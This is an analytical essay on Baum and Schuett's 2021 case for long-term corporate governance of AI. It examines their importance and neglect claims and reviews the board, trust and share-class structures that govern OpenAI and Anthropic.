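# Baum and Schuett's "The Case for Long-Term Corporate Governance of AI"

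## The 2021 post and what it means by corporate governance

Corporate governance, in the broad sense, covers how people manage, operate, regulate and finance companies. Seth Baum and Jonas Schuett published a post about the corporate governance of artificial intelligence (AI) on the Effective Altruism Forum on 3 November 2021, according to the forum's *Corporate governance* topic page. They argued that people concerned with AI's effects on the distant future should give corporate governance as much attention as public policy. Baum works at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank that studies threats to civilisation. Schuett was then at the Legal Priorities Project, a legal research group, and the post discloses that he had just finished an internship at the AI company DeepMind. He now publishes as Jonas Freund and leads the risk management team at the Centre for the Governance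 of AI (GovAI), according to its *Jonas Freund* page.

Baum and Schuett wrote mainly for effective altruists, who use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Many are longtermists, who think the effects of present actions on the far future matter enormously. Baum and Schuett call their wider audience "long-term AI communities", which also include transhumanists, who hope to use technology to outgrow human limits, and professionals who work on advanced AI.

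### Three claims

The post claims that the corporate governance of AI is an important part of governing AI for the long term, that the communities that care about the long term have relatively neglected it, and that there are things they could do to make progress on it. GCRI repeated these claims when it announced the publication.

Effective altruists would recognise the pattern at once. Importance, neglectedness and tractability are the three tests they commonly use to compare causes. Holden Karnofsky developed the framework around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, as the EA Forum's *ITN framework* page recounts. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours later put numbers on it. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the three tests are factors that multiply out to the good an extra dollar does:

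> good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The three factors are importance, tractability and neglectedness. Neglect raises a problem's priority because people tend to take the best opportunities first. An extra $1 million raises spending by 10% on a problem that gets $10 million a year, and by only 0.1% on one that gets $1 billion.

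Baum and Schuett made each claim in words, with some counts of projects and publications as support, and did not attempt the calculation. But one warning from 80,000 Hours still applies to them. The answer depends on how one defines the problem, and one has to use the same definition when judging importance and neglect.

### What the definition takes in

Baum and Schuett define corporate governance as "the ways in which corporations are managed, operated, regulated, and financed". Their examples include a corporation's legal status, the relations between its investors and executives, the flow of information into and out of the company, and particular operational decisions by its staff. "Long-term corporate governance of AI" applies to corporate development and deployment of AI "that could affect the long-term future", where the long term can mean millions of years or more.

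Much of the post's concern is with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of thinking, which may arrive within decades. Present-day AI also counts if it could affect the far future, as do steps that a company or government takes now. Because "could" is a low bar, it is hard to name a leading AI company whose main products certainly fall below it.

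Three cases show how much the definition lets in.

- **A board dismisses a chief executive.** The board of directors has final responsibility for a corporation and appoints its chief executive. Shareholders, who own the company's stock, normally elect the directors. A dismissal falls under management, and this is what most people would picture on hearing "corporate governance".
- **An engineer refuses a task.** The engineer has no formal authority over company policy, but operational decisions count, so the refusal does too.
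- **A state passes a law that requires AI companies to publish their safety policies.** The law regulates companies and changes what information leaves them. It counts on both grounds.

The third case is also public policy. Baum and Schuett accept the overlap and call public policy one way to improve corporate governance. The overlap makes their request for equal attention hard to measure, because the work of a researcher who drafts such a law counts as both.

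Other writers define corporate governance differently. In a December 2023 article for *Harvard Business Review*, the Harvard professor Roberto Tallarita argued that corporate governance cannot replace "the public governance of catastrophic risks", as Board Agenda reported. Tallarita treats regulation as the alternative to corporate governance, while Baum and Schuett treat it as a part of corporate governance, so quoting him against them is partly a disagreement about what the term means.

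Economists usually define corporate governance more narrowly still. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *A Survey of Corporate Governance*, took the subject to be how those who finance a company make sure of "getting a return on their investment". Investors provide the money, but managers decide how to use it. No contract can cover every situation, and investors seldom know enough to make the decisions themselves, which is why they hired managers. In one of Shleifer and Vishny's examples, a manager who owns no shares starts a project that costs the investors $20 because it brings the manager $10 of personal benefit. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, with shareholders as the principals and managers as their agents. Corporate governance in the narrow sense is the set of remedies: pay tied to performance, monitoring by the board or a large shareholder, and legal duties of loyalty.

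Tirole (2005) adopts this definition in *The Theory of Corporate Finance* but concedes that it is narrow. He notes the standard objection that employees, communities, suppliers and customers also have a stake in how a firm is run. Under the narrow definition, the engineer's refusal is at most a failure of supervision, and the disclosure law matters only so far as it protects investors.

The deeper difference is about whom the company should serve. A company that rushed a dangerous AI system to market and passed the profits to its shareholders could be well governed in the narrow sense, but Baum and Schuett would call it badly governed. They compare the task of aligning corporations with the public interest to the alignment problem in AI research, which is to make an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. They also point to legal forms that bind a company less closely to its shareholders'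 interests, such as the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance those interests with a stated public benefit. The AI company Anthropic has that form.

### The nine actors

The broad definition comes from an earlier paper, *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2021). In it, Cihon, Schuett and Baum surveyed what nine kinds of actor inside and outside a company can do to improve its handling of AI. They believed theirs was the first such survey.

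| Actor | What it can do | A case from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Set policies, build review processes and oversight bodies, shape the company's culture | OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019 and reviewed the effects between them |
| Workers | Shape AI systems directly; press management through letters, leaks, walkouts and unions | Google staff opposed a military drone project |
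| Investors | Raise concerns, vote on resolutions, replace the board, sell their shares, sue | Amazon shareholders proposed limits on facial recognition sales in 2019, and lost |
| Partners and competitors | Use contracts and market power; set an example that rivals follow | IBM stopped selling facial recognition to police in 2020, then Amazon and Microsoft did |
| Industry consortia | Work out best practices and turn them into standards | The Partnership on AI began guidance on publishing risky research |
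| Nonprofits | Research, campaign, build coalitions, educate | The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) campaigned against Amazon's facial recognition sales |
| The public | Choose products, vote, protest | An outcry over privacy met Google's camera glasses |
| The media | Investigate companies and publicise what they find | *The New York Times* exposed the facial recognition company Clearview |
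| Governments | Make binding rules, offer incentives, buy selectively, encourage voluntary standards, inform the public | San Francisco and Boston banned police use of facial recognition |

These actors differ greatly in power. Cihon and colleagues think management is perhaps the most important. Investors can replace the board, but activist investors launched 205 campaigns in 2019 and won only 76 board seats. Companies can also issue share classes with different voting and economic rights, which lets the founders of Alphabet, Google's parent company, hold a majority of the votes without owning a majority of the stock. An investor proposal for a board committee on societal risk failed at Alphabet, partly because the founders didn't support it. Governments can fine companies, but Facebook made nearly $18.5 billion in profit in 2019, the year of its record $5 billion privacy settlement.

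The survey has limits that carry over to the post. Its cases come mostly from large American companies, and the three authors call them partly a convenience sample. The cases also concern the public interest today, and facial recognition and drones are much more prominent in them than AGI. The paper makes the link to the far future only by suggesting, near its end, that early arrangements may persist and shape how companies govern much more capable systems. That is plausible, but none of the cases tests it. The paper also wrongly stated that academic AI researchers publish less than corporate ones. GCRI (2021) later corrected this to say that they publish substantially more.

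### Project Maven, and the letters that failed

The survey's best-known case is Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme that used AI to classify the content of drone video. In 2018 the technology site Gizmodo reported on Google's part in the project, based on a leak. More than 3,000 Google employees then signed an open letter against the work. Google's management later announced that the company would leave the project and publish principles for future defence and intelligence work.

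Cihon and colleagues see a repeatable sequence here. Someone leaks the project to the press, other workers can then object without having to expose it themselves, and a letter turns their scattered unease into a specific demand. The workers have leverage because skilled AI staff are hard to replace, but they would have less if the supply of trained people caught up with demand. Much the same happened that year with Dragonfly, Google's censored search engine for China. An anonymous source told The Intercept about the project, over 1,000 employees signed a letter, and management eventually ended it.

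Gizmodo did not identify its sources on Project Maven as Google workers, and the survey treats a leak by workers only as a likely explanation. But Schuett (2021), in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, stated as fact that workers leaked the information.

The same tactic failed at Amazon. In 2018, hundreds of employees signed a letter demanding that the company stop selling facial recognition to law enforcement, but management continued. About 6,000 signed another letter against the use of AI in oil extraction, and shareholders backed it with their own resolution, but management did not stop that either. The oil letter had about twice as many signatures as the Maven letter, so the number of signatures cannot be what decides these disputes. Management's receptiveness seems a better explanation, though the survey offers no systematic comparison. Google itself became less receptive,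 and by 2021 it had hired moderators for its internal forums and ended the regular meetings where staff could question executives.

Amazon did stop selling facial recognition technology to police in 2020, after the killing of George Floyd and the protests that followed. Cihon and colleagues suggest that the ACLU's campaign, which the ACLU itself had reported as unsuccessful, may have laid the groundwork. The employees' letter may also have helped, but its effect can't be separated from that of the protests, research and rival companies, which all pushed in the same direction.

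### What the post proposes

Baum and Schuett want future work to combine scholarship with practical experience and to be as free as possible from companies' financial self-interest. They make three proposals.

1. **Build expertise.** Some of it should come from people in practical jobs: governance posts at AI companies, regulators, news organisations that cover the industry. The rest should come from researchers at universities and nonprofits, and funders should pay for those hires.
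2. **Generate ideas.** The post lists new kinds of corporate structure, activism by employees and by shareholders, whistleblowing, oversight boards, teams that handle compliance and risk, and the care of a company's reputation. It also suggests extending Baum and Schuett's earlier work on certification, in which a company earns a credential by meeting set standards, to AGI.
3. **Evaluate priorities.** Someone should work out which opportunities matter most, with due caution, because the effects are uncertain and the opportunities depend on one another.

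The post doesn't rank the ideas on its list, and neither does the survey, so the support for the tractability claim is weak. Baum and Schuett show that there are things to do, but 80,000 Hours defines tractability by how much of the problem extra effort would solve. A funder who could pay for only one hire could not tell from the post whether to choose a specialist in whistleblower protection or one in company structures.

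## Whether corporate governance is important and neglected

Baum and Schuett argue that corporate governance is important because companies lead the development of AI, companies will stay important even if governments do more, and a company's governance changes what it builds. The post gives numbers for the first premise and a short argument for the second. The argument depends most on the third premise, which has the least support.

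### Who builds advanced AI

The numbers come from GCRI, which in 2020 found 72 active projects to develop AGI. Companies ran 45 of them, academic groups 15, nonprofits six and governments three. (That makes 69. The post doesn't account for the other three.)

A count of projects is weak evidence of who leads, because it gives DeepMind the same weight as a small university group, and a government project with a wartime budget would add only one to the total. Some projects are also hard to classify. For example, Baum and Schuett list OpenAI as a company but note that it was part nonprofit.

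The premise is still right, and the evidence from 2026 is much better. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the strongest models available to the public. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* ranked Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and of SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, though it based this on business momentum and not on tests of the models. Money separates these companies from everyone else. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and has commitments of roughly $800 billion for computing power, according to the blogger Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). No university spends on anything like that scale. Because so few companies lead, the governance of three or four matters a great deal, and the argument hardly depends on most of the 45 in the survey.

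Baum and Schuett expect companies to stay important because AI is too commercially valuable for them to leave alone and because they are already heavily involved. The second premise would fail if a state took over the leading laboratories and ran them, which is no longer far-fetched. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), a review of Anthropic's IPO prospectus, lists possible nationalisation among the political risks. But a government can take a large stake in the companies without running them. Axios reported that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a US sovereign wealth fund that would receive half the shares in the big AI companies. Those companies would still build the models, and it would matter even more who voted the shares and for what purpose.

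### Whether governance changes what a company builds

Baum and Schuett support the third premise with two scenarios and one event. In the first scenario, a single AGI takes over the world. On current trends, a company will probably have built it, and a good outcome may depend on that company's safety and ethical standards. In the second, which they take from work by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, the direction of the whole industry determines the outcome, so it matters whether the industry's values match the public interest.

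Companies' conduct matters in both scenarios, but neither gives a reason to think a different board, legal form or set of internal rules would change it. In the first scenario, a company might cut corners under any structure because a rival was a month behind.

The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft created tensions, which may have contributed to some employees leaving to found Anthropic as a public benefit corporation. So a financing decision may have changed where some people worked, and Anthropic's founders evidently thought legal form mattered. But in 2021 the company was in its first year, and Baum and Schuett could not point to an AI system that Anthropic had built differently because of its legal form. The departures also gave OpenAI a direct competitor. The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026)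 reported that in September 2026 Anthropic was considering a new release to counter the momentum of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for an industry-wide slowdown.

The comparison with AI alignment illustrates the premise but isn't evidence for it. Just as an AI system may pursue whatever its training rewarded, a company tends to pursue what benefits its investors and managers, even at the public's expense. Corporate governance corresponds to training and oversight in this comparison. Baum and Schuett think governance can succeed, citing the legal scholar Lynn Stout, who called it a myth that companies must maximise value for shareholders, and the rise of stakeholder capitalism, which gives weight to everyone a company affects.

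The analogy is a useful warning against trusting mission statements, since an AI model's description of its own goals is also poor evidence of how it will behave. But it assumes that the available tools work, which the third premise has to establish. Also, a company that sincerely serves the public can still build an AI system that does not serve it.

Better evidence has appeared since. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, gives the company's public benefit purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*, the company also disclosed in the prospectus that it had delayed training a new frontier model by more than a month to better protect model weights, the numbers that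 make up a trained model, from theft. A decision about safeguards therefore affected when the company trained a model. This evidence is modest, though, because weights are among an AI company's most valuable property, and a firm that cared only about profit might have accepted the same delay.

### Competition

A company that restrains itself may lose to one that doesn't. If so, governance affects which company builds a dangerous system but not whether anyone builds it. Anthropic's conduct in 2026 strongly supports this objection.

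Anthropic's safety policy once committed it to pausing development under certain conditions, but the company removed that commitment on 24 February 2026, according to the blog essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". In a paper that June, Anthropic wrote that more time to deal with AI's effects would probably be good, but that everyone could end up less safe "if a slowdown simply lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically". The company would be prepared to slow down or pause if other leading companies and governments agreed to the same conditions, according to Wealth Professional's *Why would an AI company headed for an IPO*.

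Anthropic gave investors the same message in its prospectus. Mowshowitz concludes from it that Anthropic is willing to act alone in bringing in outside evaluators but not in slowing frontier AI development. He also infers that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue.

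In *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a debate on the forum LessWrong, one participant called a pause by one company irreversible and very unlikely to spread. Another doubted that Anthropic would be able to solve alignment in time if a company that overtook it could not. Supporters of a pause can reply that Anthropic would give up little safety by stopping if the next leader would do about as well. This reply has some force, but it depends on rivals being about equally careful, and Anthropic's whole argument is that they may not be.

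Companies even consider their competitors when judging risk. Anthropic's policy lets it argue that its systems add relatively little to the risk that other companies' systems already pose. Sharma's *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (2026) explains that if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on that argument, the risk report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body independent of investors that elects most of the board. The approvals add a check, but the argument still ties Anthropic's standards to those of its rivals. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes research that raised concerns about policies that let a company weaken its safeguards because of a competitor's release.

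Competition doesn't rule out every kind of restraint. A month's delay for security and access for outside evaluators both have costs, and Anthropic accepted both alone. A long halt to work on new capabilities could cost it the lead, so companies would have to stop together. Jide Alaga and Schuett have proposed a way to do this:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
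2. When a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. The companies investigate the dangerous capability and reduce the risk.
5. Work resumes once the models meet set safety thresholds.

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so the legal risk depends on how much commitment the scheme requires. According to an analysis in Lawfare, there is little risk if each company decides for itself under public pressure, because there is no agreement. But a scheme without commitments does little to reassure a company that its rivals will stop too. Lawmakers could remove the legal obstacle, though they would then be solving a corporate governance problem through public policy.

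### Pressure from the state

A government can also put pressure on a company, however the company is structured. Anthropic refused to give the US government permission to use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Donald Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Department of War (the Pentagon) designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk".

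Anthropic went to court, and in August a federal district court largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had retaliated against it in violation of the First Amendment. In September a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation. Nolan reported that by late October Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

The dispute is some evidence for the third premise. Anthropic lost federal business because it kept a limit on the use of its products, and a company with other priorities might have dropped the limit. But neither its legal form nor its trust shielded it from the designation. Its win in August came under the First Amendment, which also protects ordinary companies. Anthropic has kept growing despite the pressure. Mowshowitz gives its third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. Still, the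 company warns investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere.

It is also unclear whether the structure caused the refusal, since the founders might have refused even if they had led an ordinary company. Testing this would require comparing companies with similar leaders but different structures, and there are too few leading AI companies for that.

### The evidence of neglect

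Baum and Schuett claim only that long-term AI communities give corporate governance little attention relative to its importance and to other work on AI. They looked at the research literature, the EA Forum and Open Philanthropy's grants.

Baum and Schuett found no foundational research on the main questions and only a little work on long-term AI. Much of the other literature covered topics such as liability law or came from business magazines and consultancies. They found some work by people close to their own communities, including the "windfall clause" of Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (a promise by companies to share very large profits from AI) and a paper on cooperation between competing AI developers. In the comments, a reader soon added a paper by Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield on how developers can cooperate on safety without breaking competition law.

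A search of the EA Forum for "corporate governance" and AI returned six results, compared with 45 for "public policy" and AI. Three were about Baum and Schuett's work. Another discussed the windfall clause, one mentioned corporate governance only to say that it was out of scope, and one was an interview with someone who claimed not to know much about it. Open Philanthropy's grants on risks from advanced AI included various public policy projects but none focused on corporate governance.

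Baum and Schuett acknowledge that keyword searches are not definitive, and they name a relevant talk that theirs missed. They also note that people at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic work on corporate governance, often without publishing the details. This is a large caveat because those employees may well have done more of the work than anyone outside, and a search of posts and grants would miss it.

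A worse problem is that Baum and Schuett judge importance by their broad definition but judge neglect on the forum by searching for a two-word phrase, the kind of mismatch 80,000 Hours warns against. A post about whistleblowers or a law on AI companies would be about corporate governance by their definition, but the search would miss it unless it used the phrase. Many of the 45 results for public policy probably belong to both subjects. The evidence does support the narrower claim that few people in these communities were publishing work on boards, ownership and internal controls in 2021.

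### Growth since 2021

More people work on these subjects now. GovAI's research team grew from 11 to 17 in 2025, and the institute set up the risk management team that Schuett leads. According to its annual report, GovAI has studied how outsiders could check whether companies follow their safety frameworks, the published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do if they find them. It also surveyed experts on risk thresholds and found that they generally agreed several parties should have a say in setting them. AI companies now ask GovAI for advice when they write their safety policies.

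Others have begun to study the subject. At least one research agenda covers the internal governance of frontier AI companies, with sections on risk assessment, incident reporting, committees, staff awareness of risk and the duties of senior managers. Legal scholars have written about the limits of corporate governance and the antitrust problem. Sharma, who sits on an OECD expert group on AI risk, has written a book on AI for company boards.

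None of this shows that corporate governance has caught up with public policy. Risk management is one of GovAI's six main lines of research, but two of the others are US policy and the design of regulation. Funding is harder to judge than staffing. The obvious check would be to repeat the 2021 post's review of grants with dollar amounts, which the post didn't include.

### Parity with public policy

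Baum and Schuett close by asking that corporate governance get "the same degree of attention and investment as public policy gets" within long-term AI governance. That doesn't follow from their earlier claims, even if all of them are true. 80,000 Hours reasons that the next dollar should go where it does the most good, and there's no reason to expect that rule to leave two fields the same size.

Tallarita, the Harvard professor, objects more fundamentally that it will be too late for a board concerned with safety to "pull the plug" once AI has become uncontrollable, and that only governments can regulate such risks. He also thinks unusual governance structures will struggle to contain the profit motive, a problem the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call "amoral drift". Board Agenda quotes him as writing that good corporate governance can at most help in a "transitional phase".

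The length of that phase matters a great deal. Tallarita wrote in 2023, and three years later companies still largely set their own pace. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei's second essay on slowing the frontier proposes principles for legislation, including required risk assessments, testing and audits, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Until lawmakers adopt such a limit, decisions about pace stay with the companies. Governments also may not always be more cautious than companies. In the Pentagon dispute, the company wanted stricter limits than the government did.

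On the pace of development, though, Tallarita has the better argument. Anthropic has a legal duty to consider humanity's long-term benefit, yet says it cannot slow frontier AI development alone. Companies have more freedom over security, disclosure and limits on how customers use their products, so extra work on corporate governance looks most worthwhile in those areas. The right split of money between the two fields depends on how much of the danger comes from the pace of development, which Baum and Schuett did not try to estimate.

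## Control of AI companies by boards, trusts and shareholders

Baum and Schuett list new kinds of corporate structure and shareholder activism among their promising ideas. OpenAI and Anthropic both have structures meant to let someone other than investors overrule management. OpenAI's board used that power to fire CEO Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was reinstated within days.

### OpenAI's board against its staff

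At the time, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI and was supposed to put the nonprofit's mission ahead of investors' returns. On 17 November the directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Altman returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, but people still dispute what happened.

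The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they had no way to run OpenAI afterwards. More than 700 of its roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. If the directors had refused, they could have kept their authority but lost almost all the staff. Microsoft had offered the employees jobs, and it had the money and computing power to continue their work.

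Google's staff had leverage over Project Maven because they were hard to replace. OpenAI's staff had the same leverage, and used it to defeat the board, which was supposed to protect the mission, after it dismissed Sam Altman. Two of the post's ideas, employee activism and new corporate structures, can therefore work against each other. The episode is weaker evidence about whether a board could stop a dangerous model, because safety wasn't the reason for the dismissal and the directors explained themselves badly. A board that held back one release for a documented reason might keep more of its staff.

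### The OpenAI Foundation

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds only 26% of the equity, but it has special voting rights that let it appoint and remove every director of the company. An agreement with California's attorney general confirms this authority.

Under the agreement, the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can also require changes to safety procedures, and it can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. According to Stokel-Walker, an internal group at OpenAI normally assesses a model and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or a designated alternative decides whether it is safe enough to release. A release that management has approved therefore goes ahead unless the committee intervenes.

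The Foundation could replace the company's directors if they defied the committee, but many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board and would be voting to remove themselves. Ellen Aprill, a professor emerita of tax law, thinks the agreement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mainly have handed out grants. But she said of the directors who sit on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

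Two of the Foundation's directors have no vote on the company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and former trustee of Anthropic's trust, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He can't block decisions there, but the Foundation no longer has to rely entirely on the company's own directors to learn what they discuss. The Foundation still has a financial reason to allow model releases, because its 26% stake is worth more if the company grows.

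### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust no stake in the profits. Under the original terms, the trust would choose one of the company's five directors, then two and eventually three (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Since February 2026, it has had the right to choose four of seven (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026).

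Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after the company sold shares to the public at $83 each. It expects to keep about $117 billion from the public offering and a private sale to seven technology companies. Its prospectus lists five classes of stock, of which the public can buy only Class A.

| Class | Holders | Share in profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other shareholders | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
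| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters only |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires it |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |

The general vote covers most of what shareholders decide, including the election of the other three directors. Class F is a single share, and issuing more stock doesn't dilute it. Its number of votes depends on the number that Class A carries:

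> Class F votes = (0.501 ÷ 0.499) × Class A votes ≈ 1.004 × Class A votes

If there were 10 billion Class A votes, the founders' one share would carry about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic then issued another billion Class A shares, the founders' share would gain slightly more than a billion votes.

The founders hold a much larger share of the votes than of the equity. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each has about 240 million Class A shares and that a block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company, so each founder owns roughly 1.4%. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would not reduce the votes of the Class F share. Their share of the general vote is above 50.1% because their Class A shares also count. Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, according to contracts filed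 with the prospectus and described in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

### Who would win a dispute at Anthropic

Suppose the trust's four directors want to delay a profitable model and the other three want to release it. The board votes 4–3 for delay, and the founders can't undo this by replacing the four, because only the trust can remove them. But if one of the four changes sides, the model is released. If one of the four seats is empty, the vote is tied 3–3, and under the charter in force before the company went public, Amodei would have broken the tie as chief executive.

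One of those seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026. The trust had not replaced Kreps by 7 October, when the LessWrong user loops (2026) described the board in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. For about five months, the trust had the right to a majority of the board but held only three of the six filled seats.

Anthropic's board might also never vote on whether to release a dangerous model. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management. They influence the company mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement that the board decide on a dangerous release. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, has explicit written power to halt a release. Directors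 chosen by Anthropic's trust would have to insist on a vote, and if management resisted, their last resort would be to dismiss the chief executive. They would then face the same problem as OpenAI's board when it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023.

50.1% of the general vote does not appear to be enough for the founders to change the trust. According to loops, the charter in force before the flotation required the trust's own consent and a supermajority of several share classes to convert the trust's special stock into ordinary stock. The trust agreement provides a separate route. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust.

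Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to have a class of employee stock break ties on some corporate issues. Employees lose this stock if they join a competitor, according to Rijo. Their vote lets them check founders who want to weaken the trust, but they may not do so in a dispute like OpenAI's, where the staff sided overwhelmingly with the chief executive. Anthropic's employees may be more committed to their company's mission, but many also own shares that a long delay could make less valuable.

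Public shareholders can't outvote the founders. Even if every Class A holder outside the founding group voted the same way, they would have less than 49.9% of the vote. Anthropic warns them in the prospectus that they generally can't affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote". The founders' company votes as a majority of its seven members chooses, so any four of them control the result, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*.

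The founders may also fail to form a majority, for example if one leaves and the other six split evenly. The Class F votes then split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so the ordinary shareholders decide the outcome. If 70% of Class A votes favour a proposal, 70% of Class F votes do too, and the proposal passes with 70% overall.

Class F disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at Anthropic for 90 days. Class A holders would then elect three directors, while the trust would still elect four, because its share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point. The trustees appoint their own successors by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Over the long term, how the five trustees choose one another may matter more than the founders' 50.1%.

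### Amoral drift

The "amoral drift" that Tallarita fears can happen through a takeover, and a 2025 piece in the *Harvard Law Review* applied the idea to AI companies. Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 each if it keeps a costly safety rule and $120 if it drops the rule. A bidder who plans to drop it offers $110. Most shareholders might prefer to keep the rule, even at that price. But each owns too little to affect the outcome and can gain $10 a share by selling, so they sell, and the bidder takes control and drops the rule.

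Anthropic's structure protects it well against this kind of takeover. A bidder who bought every Class A share would have only 49.9% of the general vote and no say over the trust's four directors.

The profit motive can also influence a company's decisions without a takeover. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic and can't vote those shares in general matters, but Anthropic still has to consider them because it needs their computing power and money. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue. The flotation gives Anthropic enough cash to survive a delay, but directors who ordered a long one would have to explain how the company would pay for computing power it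 wasn't using. Zinner adds that the suppliers' contractual rights are not evidence that any supplier has pressured Anthropic.

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in the same month that the trust gained its right to four seats. The change looks like drift, but a sincere guardian of the mission might also have accepted the company's argument about less careful rivals. This is a lasting difficulty with the theory, because commercial pressure and an honest change of mind can lead a company to the same decision, and outsiders can't easily tell which was the cause.

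### Guardians with too much power, or too little

Fried and Reiter (2026) worry that people appointed to protect a company's mission could harm both its investors and the mission, a danger they call "Ben and Jerry's risk". Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and left an independent board in charge of its social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in the Palestinian territories occupied by Israel, and several American states sold their investments in Unilever in response. Unilever then sold the Israeli business to a local licensee, who carried on selling in the territories.

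If Anthropic's directors held back a model out of excessive caution, shareholders would lose money and a less careful competitor might take the lead. Shareholders could not vote out the trustees responsible. Supporters of Anthropic's trust can answer that one overcautious trustee could not block anything, because that takes four directors, and that the founders and employees have a way to overrule the trust. A financial stake would give the trustees a reason to avoid needless losses, but also a reason to approve a risky release. OpenAI's Foundation has such a stake, while Anthropic says its trustees hold no equity and take no share of the profits.

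Other critics make the opposite charge, that the trust is powerless. They can point to the board seat it left empty for months and its lack of authority over strategy. The founders also helped select the first trustees, and Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". When Anthropic filed its prospectus, one of the five trustee positions was vacant. The four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

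A trust that elects four of seven directors can ultimately replace the chief executive, so calling it powerless goes too far. Bernanke and Fontaine also have experience of institutions under political pressure, which may be as useful in a crisis as technical knowledge. The better criticism is that the trust has much more power over who runs Anthropic than over particular decisions. To stop one model, it might have to threaten a change of leadership. Anthropic could fix much of this by requiring board approval for certain releases, including the votes of most of the directors elected by the trust.

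### Shareholder resolutions

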